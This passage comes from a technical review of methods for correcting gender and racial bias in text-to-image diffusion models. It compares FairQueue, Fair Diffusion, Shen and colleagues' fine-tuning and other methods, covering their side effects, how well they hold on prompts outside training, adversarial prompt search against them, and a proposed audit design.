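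| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Gender written into the prompt | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.586 |

FairQueue made the best pictures but hardly corrected the gender skew. This may be because it starts steering late, while recent models make gender recognisable early in the generation process.

FairImagen corrected much more of the skew but modestly reduced quality. Adding more noise made its results fairer but lowered the other two scores. When it corrected gender and race together for "CEO", the backgrounds and style of the pictures changed too, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the stronger noise.

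This loss comes from the method rather than from fairness itself, since writing the gender into the prompt balanced the pictures better and also raised their quality. Some of the drop in prompt match may also be an artefact of CLIP, which associates "CEO" with men and so may give a good picture of a female chief executive a lower score.

### Correcting one attribute can skew another

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced UCE, reports that Stable Diffusion drew men in 50% of pictures of "a person", 48% of "a black person" and 96% of "a native american person". A correction that made half of the people Black and half Native American would therefore raise the share of men from 50% to 72%, even though it didn't target gender.

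Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, tested whether correcting one attribute skews others, across 26 occupations and eight attributes, including gender, age, ethnicity, clothing and emotion. They used ITI-GEN to correct one attribute at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and measured how far each of the others was from equal shares before and after. In 29.4% of cases, another attribute moved further from equal shares.

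That figure is hard to interpret because it counts even the smallest change. With about 48 pictures per prompt, a correction with no side effects could still appear to worsen another attribute up to half the time. The large effects are more convincing. For athletes in Stable Diffusion 3.5, balancing ethnicity would worsen the gender score by an estimated 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. Side effects can also help, as when varying ethnicity widens the range of ages.

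Their estimates come from ordinary prompts such as "a photo of a South Asian athlete", so a developer can look for likely side effects before building a correction. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with what happened after ITI-GEN's corrections. The researchers also built InterMit, which uses the estimates to choose which attribute to correct next and writes the attribute combinations into the prompts. InterMit left less bias than ITI-GEN (0.33 against 0.52), and 99% of its pictures contained a person, compared with 92.8% of ITI-GEN's.

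Editing a model's weights to change how it depicts one occupation can also change how it depicts others. Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag (*MIST*, 2024) warn that an edit that makes the model show more women as engineers could do the same for teachers, who are often women already. UCE reduces this risk with a list of concepts to protect, but its list for firefighters contained 225 professions. MIST needs no such list. It edits the weights using only the embedding of the marker that ends the prompt. This embedding summarises the whole prompt, and using it seems to affect little besides the chosen attribute.

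### When a combination never appears

Gender and race can each be balanced while a combination of the two is missing, as in the earlier example of software developers. Even a score calculated over all the combinations can make the missing combination look minor, as in this invented set of 100 firefighters.

| Group | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Black | 17 | 8 | 25 |
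| Asian | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Indian | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The deviation ratio is 0 for gender and 0 for race, even though the set contains no Indian women. Calculated over all eight combinations of gender and race, the ratio is still only 0.125/0.875, or 0.14, so the set could be mistaken for a nearly balanced one.

This helps interpret the results for EFA, which can draw a combination such as "Indian female" directly. For prompts with a place, its average ratio over the eight combinations fell from 0.50 to 0.05. An occupation missing a combination would have a ratio of at least 0.14, so few occupations can have been missing one. Adding two age groups makes 16 combinations, and an occupation missing one could then have a ratio as low as 0.07. EFA's average was 0.08, so some combinations could have been missing.

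FairImagen also treats each combination of gender and race as its own group, but its main results score gender and race separately, which cannot rule out a missing combination. When it corrected both attributes together, it scored lower on each than when it corrected that attribute alone, with 0.54 instead of 0.56 for gender and 0.32 instead of 0.39 for race. In the same test, FairQueue raised the race score from 0.19 to 0.34 but lowered the gender score from 0.16 to 0.06, leaving gender more skewed than in the original model.

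Shen and colleagues also trained a model on gender and race together. In one of their examples, the bias across combinations of the two fell from 0.24 to 0.06. In another, the gender gap rose from 0 to 0.10, a split of about 55 to 45. Chance could explain that rise.

### Does the model still draw what the user asks for?

Someone who asks for "a female firefighter" should get an image of a woman, however the correction changes neutral prompts, but projection can prevent this. In the earlier two-number example, projection moved "a firefighter" from (1.4, 0.2) to (0.8, −0.6). Suppose "a female firefighter" starts at (0.2, −1.4). Its component along the gender direction is 0.2 × 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.8 = −1.0, and removing that component also gives (0.8, −0.6). The two prompts now have the same embedding, so the word "female" has no effect.

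Real models can fail in this way. *SANER* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion with a projected version of CLIP drew men for "A photo of a female doctor". With SANER's own correction, the images matched the stated gender every time.

In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five corrections on SDXL with 83 occupations and ten pictures per prompt. The table shows four of the corrections.

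| Correction | Wrong gender when the prompt states one | Average share of the majority gender for neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 83.3% |
| DeAR | 44.6% | 99.9% |
| Prompt-Debias | 42.5% | 82.8% |
| SFID | 0.8% | 81.6% |
| SPD | 0.8% | 78.7% |

With DeAR, the error rates for prompts asking for men and for women differed by 89 points, so the model drew almost everyone as the same gender whatever the user requested. On another model, CoDi, DeAR's error rate was 5.4%. SPD, the researchers' own method, also uses projection but adds back a neutral average. It kept the gender stated in the prompt but left most of the skew in place. With ten pictures per occupation, a balanced model would average about 62% in the last column.

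These tests cover gender, and the evidence for race is indirect. Zhao and colleagues removed directions that predict age from CLIP's embeddings of face photographs, then trained simple classifiers on what remained. Removing five directions hardly affected accuracy for the other attributes, but removing ten cut it from 71% to 31% for race and from 95% to 55% for gender. A strong age correction could therefore make it harder for a model to follow a request for an image of a Black woman.

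Methods that draw an attribute at random can contradict the user. EFA, for example, trains its network to produce a woman from some prompts that contain "male person". Checking the prompt for a stated attribute first, as in the DivBench test, can prevent this. If the check missed one stated gender in ten and the draw were even, the method would still steer about 5% of requests for a woman towards a man.

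## Do corrections hold on prompts that were not audited?

Developers mostly build and test corrections on short prompts that name an occupation, but users can write any prompt. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on "a photo of the face of a teacher, a person" and on the same sentence for many other occupations, but not firefighters. The table shows how a held-out prompt can differ from the training prompts.

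| What changes | Example of a held-out prompt |
|---|---|
| Occupation | a photo of the face of a firefighter, a person |
| Amount of description | a tired firefighter drinking coffee at dawn, oil painting |
| Number of people | a photo of the faces of two firefighters, two people |
| Object or colour attached to the person | a firefighter wearing a pink hat |
| Subject | a person playing tennis |
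| Language | ein Foto von einem Feuerwehrmann |
| Base model | any of these prompts in a newer model |

### New occupations in the same sentence

The fine-tuning method by Shen and colleagues has had the most thorough test, on 50 occupations not used in training. Correcting gender alone reduced the gender gap (the difference between the shares of men and women) from 0.67 to 0.23. Correcting gender and race together reduced it to 0.16, and reduced the race gap from 0.42 to 0.09. With four racial groups, a race gap of 0.5 means that every picture for a prompt shows the same group. The correction therefore carries over well to new occupations, although training covered 1,000 occupations, so most of the 50 probably closely resembled one of them.

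Embedding Arithmetic derived its directions from only ten occupations, but it also worked on most of the new occupations tested. It failed on flight attendants in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which shows that a fixed steering strength can be too weak for a new occupation if the model's default is strong.

The main scores for *LightFair* are weaker evidence about new occupations because its training procedure takes a named occupation as input and its default test covers only six (doctor, CEO, taxi driver, nurse, artist and teacher). Developers using SelfDebias prepare new clusters for each family of prompts, so its good results for faces do not show how it would perform on other families.

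Small changes in a prompt's wording may weaken a correction. *LightFair* tested the fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues with the prompt "Photo portrait of a doctor, a person" and the same wording for five other occupations. The gender gap fell from 0.73 to 0.38, a smaller improvement than in the original test. The wording is only one possible cause, since these six occupations may be harder to correct than the original 50.

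In the same comparison, Fair Diffusion did not reduce the gender gap (0.73 before, 0.79 after), although Friedrich and colleagues had used it to bring the medians for 150 occupations into their fair band. The steering clearly changed the pictures, about as much as fine-tuning did. *LightFair* suggests that the method over-corrected, turning mostly male occupations into mostly female ones. The gap score does not show which gender is in the majority, so it cannot confirm this. Different steering settings could also explain why the two results conflict.

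### Longer descriptions and several people

Shen and colleagues also tested their jointly trained model on 40 captions from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images chosen for their visual appeal. Each caption names an occupation and adds a style or scene, as in "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." In another test, they kept the training sentence but asked for two or three people. The table shows the gaps before and after correction. For pictures of several people, the gaps include every face.

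| Test prompts | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 new occupations, training sentence | 0.67 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.09 |
| Two people, almost the training sentence | 0.43 → 0.18 | 0.45 → 0.15 |
| Three people, almost the training sentence | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.44 → 0.19 |
| 40 captions with a style or scene | 0.60 → 0.32 | 0.39 → 0.30 |

The correction worked much better on prompts that added people than on prompts that added description. On the captions, it removed about half of the gender gap but less than a quarter of the race gap. The remaining gender gap of 0.32 corresponds to a split of 66 to 34. This was the best result of the four methods tested; Unified Concept Editing and an ethical appeal in the prompt each left a gap of 0.51. Equal shares are a debatable target for some captions, such as "beautiful flamenco dancer posing on a studio background".

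An independent test by Park, Lee and colleagues supports this. When they added a suitable location to each occupation prompt, the fine-tuning removed only about a fifth of the gender skew.

*LightFair* shows a similar loss. On 30 captions from the same collection, the gender gap in Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.61 to 0.48, compared with a fall from 0.73 to 0.30 on the standard sentence. With two people, the gap fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in version 1.5, but only from 0.65 to 0.54 in version 2.1. These results do not support the paper's claim that the method is "equally effective across diverse prompts".

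### Prompts without an occupation

A correction trained on occupations may not help with a prompt such as "a person doing yoga". To address this, Shen and colleagues added 250 sports, 150 captions with a style or scene, and 40 personal descriptions such as "hot personal trainer" to the training set, then tested the model on new prompts of each kind.

The gender gap fell from 0.56 to 0.37 for sports, from 0.41 to 0.31 for captions and from 0.37 to 0.18 for personal descriptions. The race gap fell more, from 0.38 to 0.11 for sports and from 0.37 to 0.19 for captions. One drawback of the broader training was that the model seemed to produce more people with a blend of male and female features. The tests on captions and personal descriptions were also small, with 19 and 10 prompts respectively.

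These prompts are new, but they are of the same kinds as the training prompts. Shen and colleagues also tested a model trained only on occupations, generating six pictures for each of 19 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. They show the pictures but don't report the share of each demographic group. In a larger sample for one prompt, which asks for a beautiful painting of a woman, the corrected model produced more Asian women than the original but no more Black or Indian women. Shen and colleagues conclude that generalisation is "somewhat limited" and that general prompts need broader training.

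### Searching for prompts that defeat a correction

All these test prompts came from a list chosen in advance. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for neutral prompts that skew a model's output as much as possible. Its method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, uses a language model to write a prompt piece by piece, while classifiers that read the image model's internal values steer the writing towards wordings that raise the share of a chosen group.

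The language model starts from "A photo of a person working as a" and has instructions not to mention gender. The search looks for the prompt s with the highest score

J(a, s) = log P(s) + λ log[ (1/K) Σᵢ P(A = a | noiseᵢ, s) ]

P(s) is the probability that the language model gives to the prompt, so the first term rewards natural wording that follows the instructions. A is the attribute, and a is the value the search targets, such as "male". The bracket is the average probability of that value over K different starting noises, and λ sets the weight of the skew relative to natural wording.

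Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate prompt ends "scientist in a laboratory" and has a log probability of −8 and an average male probability of 0.60. Another ends "scientist lost in thought at a computer", with values of −15 and 0.95. The ordinary prompt scores higher at λ = 10 (−13.1 against −15.5), but the skewed one scores higher at λ = 100 (−20.1 against −59.1).

At each step the program compares 100 candidate beginnings, using K = 10 noises for each, and keeps the best ten. The classifiers run on half-finished latents, so the program does not have to finish any images. One prompt still takes up to 20,000 passes through the denoising network, or about 2.4 minutes on an H100 GPU.

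Plitsis and colleagues collected 100 prompts per search and used a language model to remove those that revealed the gender. They then generated ten new pictures for each remaining prompt and labelled them with a different classifier, trained by Shen and colleagues. The result is therefore not due only to lucky noise or errors specific to the search classifier.

They searched Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two corrected versions of it, one fine-tuned with Shen and colleagues' method and one using DiffLens. The table gives the share of men, with 95% margins of one to six points.

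| Prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated occupation prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Ordinary prompts from the language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to lean male subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Search, λ = 10 | 76% | 64% | 45% |
| Search, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The original model's 53% looks fair only because mostly male and mostly female occupations cancel out. The fine-tuned model's 49% reflects a real correction, as its results for separate occupations show. That correction weakened when a language model wrote the prompts, even without any search. On these prompts, the share of men was still 10 points lower than with the original model, which removed about half of the excess over an equal split. Under the strongest searches, the difference was 15 points.

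For the fine-tuned model, the search did little better than simply asking the language model for prompts that sound neutral but lean male. Those prompts raised the share of men to 73%, within the margin of error of the search's 76%, so an auditor with no access to the model's internal values could have found most of this weakness.

DiffLens failed differently. It overcorrected on the curated prompts, producing 69% women, while the strongest male search raised the share of men to 67%. Ordinary prompts gave 44% men, which looks almost balanced, but an excessive push towards women may have partly offset the prompts' male lean. A figure near 50% on one list of prompts therefore doesn't guarantee balance on another.

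#### Searches for women and for racial groups

The search was less successful in other directions. The table gives results for the fine-tuned model. The last column comes from the strongest search for each row's group.

| Share of | Curated prompts | Ordinary prompts | Searched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51% | 36% | 42% |
| White people | 28% | 48% | 40% |
| Black people | 23% | 13% | 19% |

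In the original model, searching for prompts that produce women raised their share from 27% on ordinary prompts to 66%. In the fine-tuned model, the search reached only 42%, so it found no set of prompts with a female majority. The search for prompts that produce White people yielded a smaller share of them than the ordinary prompts did.

The results on ordinary prompts therefore matter more for race. The target was 25% for each of four groups, and the images from the curated prompts came close. When the language model wrote its own descriptions of people at work, the share of White people rose by 20 points and the share of Black people fell by 10. The classifier's "White" group also includes Middle Eastern and Latino people. This shift agrees with the weak correction for race that Shen and colleagues found on web captions.

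#### What a search cannot measure

A search can show that failures exist but not how often users meet them, because it selects prompts that cause failures. GPT-5 rated the strongest searches' prompts 2.60 for plausibility, compared with 3.76 for ordinary prompts from the language model. Of the 100 prompts in the male search on the fine-tuned model, 22 revealed the gender and had to be removed.

Some prompts that sound neutral may still describe a particular kind of person. For example, Plitsis and colleagues show a prompt about an engineer serving cake in a red dress with a pearl. A user who wrote this might well expect a woman, so it is not obvious that half the pictures should show men.

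Ten pictures are also too few to judge a single prompt. A medical professional in a lab coat was a man in 67% of pictures when holding a stethoscope and in 30% when holding a clipboard. Chance alone could produce a difference this large, so the clipboard may not be the cause, even though the prompts otherwise match. Averages over many prompts are much more reliable.

Plitsis and colleagues also searched for skewed prompts about objects, activities and places, and for skewed prompts with several people, but only in uncorrected models. For activities in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search raised the share of men from 35% to 73%. A correction might reduce that figure, but measuring by how much would require running the same search on a corrected model.

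### Clothes, colours and objects

In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) tested whether corrections survive additions to the prompt, as in "an assistant wearing a pink hat", where the hat may carry a gender association separate from the assistant's. They used 36 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, first alone and then with an object or a coloured object, and generated 200 images for each occupation.

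They measured the gender skew with a fairness discrepancy, where 0 means equal shares. VQAScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, according to a vision-language model. Because a correction can balance the genders by ruining the picture, they combined the two in an alignment-aware fairness score:

AFS = 2(1 − FD) · VQA / [(1 − FD) + VQA]

This score is a harmonic mean, so a low value on either measure pulls it down. A perfect score is 1. For example, if the shares are equal but the prompt match is 0.33, the score is 0.50.

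The comparison included Distribution Guidance, FairQueue and SelfDisc, which steers with directions found inside the model. Li and colleagues also tested their own method, Context Bias Control. It removes the gender component from the embeddings of words such as "pink" and "hat", then adds gender information back during denoising whenever the picture leans too far toward one gender.

| Method | Skew, profession alone | Prompt match, profession alone | Combined score, profession alone | Combined score, with objects |
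|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| SelfDisc | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Distribution Guidance | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Context Bias Control | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Adding objects to the prompts made the results of existing corrections at most slightly worse, although Li and colleagues blame the objects for the corrections' failures. SelfDisc and Distribution Guidance had hardly reduced the skew for professions alone. With objects added, their combined scores fell by 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the uncorrected model, while FairQueue's score rose.

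Objects also did not make the uncorrected model more skewed on average, since its discrepancy was 0.69 in both tests. But they did change the skew for individual professions, in both directions. The skew for nurses fell from 0.97 to 0.63, and for secretaries it rose from 0.59 to 0.68. A scarf raised the skew for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9, while a briefcase reduced it for secretaries, and an average over many objects would hide these effects.

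FairQueue balanced gender almost perfectly here, but many of its pictures no longer showed a recognisable profession. Fu and colleagues found instead that it followed prompts well but barely corrected gender. The two studies used different base models and settings, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Context Bias Control kept the skew at 0.04 on prompts with objects, and its prompt match of 0.62 nearly equalled the uncorrected model's 0.63. This is promising, but Li and colleagues chose the method's two main settings by comparing scores on compositional prompts and reported the best combination. A fair test would fix the settings before trying new objects.

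The gender labels need checking too, because they come from CLIP. Li and colleagues found that CLIP's embedding of "pink" is close to its average embedding of pictures of women. CLIP might therefore be more likely to label someone in a pink hat as a woman, regardless of the face. Cropping the picture to the face, or asking people to label a sample, would show how much of the measured skew comes from the hat's effect on the labels.

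### A broader benchmark

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, tested eight models on 47,040 prompts, generating eight pictures per prompt. The prompts cover 179 occupations, 11 kinds of social relation and 12 pairs of opposite characteristics such as "rich" and "poor". Only some state a person's sex, race or age. A vision-language model labelled the pictures. Fine-tuning had raised its accuracy to 97.9% on 1,000 generated images.

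For neutral prompts, the implicit bias score compares the generated shares p with target shares q:

S = ½ [ (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) + 1 ]

*BiasIG* multiplies the score by 100, so 100 means that the proportions match. The eight uncorrected models scored between 82.35 (PixArt-Σ) and 89.32 (SDXL). Luo and colleagues tested three corrections on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored 86.64 before correction. Fair Diffusion raised the score to 89.18, the fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues to 92.29, and PreciseDebias, which rewrites prompts with a language model, to 93.44.

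These gains look small partly because the scale is compressed. If the target is an even split, a model that draws only men still scores 85.4 for gender, and a split of 80 to 20 scores 92.9.

A bigger problem is that the benchmark and the corrections have different targets. *BiasIG* uses US workforce figures for occupations and world population data elsewhere, while Fair Diffusion and the fine-tuned model aim for equal shares. Women make up 20.3% of software developers in the US workforce, so a set of pictures with equal numbers of women and men would score 93.0. The SDXL portraits that Sim and colleagues generated, with two women and 92 men, would score 98.7. A correction can therefore achieve equal shares and still lower the score. The improvements are evidence that the corrections have some effect across a wide range of prompts, but the size of the score is a poor measure of how well they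 work.

*BiasIG* also has a manifestation factor, which is more informative about prompts without an occupation. It compares pairs such as "a rich person" and "a poor person". The factor starts at 50, falls if a model draws too many White people for both prompts, and rises if it draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor". It fell from 64.0 in the original model to 58.3 with Fair Diffusion, 57.6 with PreciseDebias and 55.9 with fine-tuning. All three corrections weakened the link between social groups and flattering or unflattering words, but none removed it.

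Luo and colleagues give an example of race correction disturbing gender balance outside the usual occupations. SDXL Turbo drew women in 51% of pictures of a tennis player. Adding "White", "Black", "East Asian" or "South Asian" to the prompt changed the share to 56%, 40%, 35% and 22%, respectively. Sampling these four groups equally would therefore lower the share of women from 51% to 38%.

### Other languages and other base models

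The tests of corrections described above used English prompts, and the corrections are likely to work less well in other languages. Klassert and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated far more White faces for German prompts than for English ones, so a correction that achieves equal shares in English may have to offset a much stronger skew in German. A lookup table with an entry for "firefighter" would also miss *Feuerwehrmann* unless someone added the German word.

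A method usually has to be prepared again for a second base model. *LightFair* trained a separate text encoder for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and Embedding Arithmetic needs separate directions for each model. Success on both models shows that the procedure can be repeated, but not that weights corrected for Stable Diffusion 1.5 will work when loaded into the many models fine-tuned from it.

*BiasIG* gives a reason to test distilled versions of a model separately. Distillation makes image generation faster by training a new model to reach a similar picture in fewer steps. SDXL scored 89.32 on implicit bias, while three distilled versions scored between 85.76 and 87.81. If distillation can change the mix of people an uncorrected model generates, it might also weaken a correction.

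The search method worked less well on newer models. To save computation, Plitsis and colleagues used one starting noise per candidate instead of ten, and the search found prompts that gave 68% men in FLUX and 71% in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Telling the language model to lean male gave 81% and 79%, so this simpler method is currently the better test for these models.

### Why do corrections weaken?

One explanation is that the training prompts were too narrow. A model trained on a single sentence may learn to balance gender mainly when that sentence appears. Shen and colleagues' results on prompts for several people fit this explanation, because those prompts stay close to the training sentence.

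Plitsis and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They trained an already fine-tuned model for another 2,000 steps, using searched prompts in one version and ordinary occupation prompts in the other. Under the strongest search for men, the version trained on searched prompts produced 47% men, compared with 71% for the other. The effect is large, but they report only the search for men. Training on searched prompts might have taught the model to handle context, or it might have pushed every prompt towards women. A search for women on the same model would distinguish the two. Narrow training also doesn't fully explain why corrections weaken on new prompts, since Shen and colleagues included 150 captions in their broader training and still removed only a quarter of the gender gap on new captions.

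The context words may instead carry a bias that the correction never addressed. In uncorrected Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% of artists were men. Adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. A correction that balances "artist" may not remove the effect of "focusing intently". It may even make the model more sensitive to such words, because a weak cue can determine gender once the occupation no longer does. The ContextBias audit found that changing the setting hardly affected the gender of strongly skewed occupations, but a setting such as a park is a weaker gender cue than a person's manner or clothes.

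Li and colleagues give an example of how hard these associations are to remove one at a time. They took the "woman" component out of different words in "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat". Removing it from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone made little difference. Removing it from the whole phrase "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced someone who looked male. Removing it from both phrases produced a hat with nobody wearing it, perhaps because the "woman" direction also contains the idea of a human being.

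Fair Diffusion may fail for the simpler reason that its lookup table has no entry for the person in the prompt. This does not explain the failures of fine-tuned models, which have no table, or Fair Diffusion's poor result in *LightFair*, where the pictures had clearly changed.

Finally, the classifier may make more mistakes on complicated pictures, where faces are smaller and hats or goggles cover them. Suppose the true split is even and the classifier labels 3% of men as women. It would report 59% men, the fine-tuned model's result on ordinary prompts, if it also labelled 21% of women as men. Two of the detectors that Lyu and colleagues tested were about that inaccurate, so labelling errors could in principle account for that result. To report the 76% men found on the searched prompts, the classifier would have to label more than half of the women as men. Errors on that scale are unlikely,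 so the searched prompts almost certainly revealed a real skew.

The evidence best fits a combination of narrow training and biased context words. The two explanations overlap, because broader training works partly by showing the model more context words.

### A test that would separate the explanations

An auditor could take 40 occupations, half of them from the correction's training set, and write each into four kinds of prompt:

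- the training sentence
- a paraphrase that adds no information, such as "a close-up picture of a firefighter"
- the training sentence with a detail that has little effect on gender in the original model, such as a grey wall
- the training sentence with a detail that has a strong effect, such as "focusing intently"

The auditor would also add each detail to "a person", with no occupation, to measure that detail's effect on its own. The original and corrected models would generate 250 pictures for every prompt from the same starting noises. People would label a random sample of the pictures without knowing which model made each one. The results should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

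| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Narrow training prompts | The correction weakens on paraphrases and neutral details too, and more for occupations outside the training set |
| Biased context words | It holds on paraphrases and neutral details but fails on strong ones, in the direction that the same detail pushes "a person" |
| Missing table entry | The corrected and original pictures are identical, and adding the entry restores the correction |
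| Classifier error | The skew shrinks or disappears when people label the pictures |

With 250 pictures per prompt, the difference between two shares would have a margin of error of about 9 points for a single occupation. Averaging over 40 occupations would narrow that margin to about 1.4 points, enough to detect effects much smaller than those Plitsis and colleagues found.

To narrow down the cause further, a developer could retrain the correction on half of the strong details and test it on the other half, including details that lean towards women. If the correction held for details that lean towards either gender, the model would have learned something general about context, rather than memorising a list of words or shifting all images towards one gender.

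To estimate how often users meet a failure, an auditor would need a different sample, drawn at random from a log of real requests. The auditor would keep only the prompts that ask for a person without stating the audited attribute. If none of 300 such prompts produced a failure, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Prompts found by search could not be used for this estimate, but they would make a useful second list for checking whether a new version of the correction has fixed known weaknesses.
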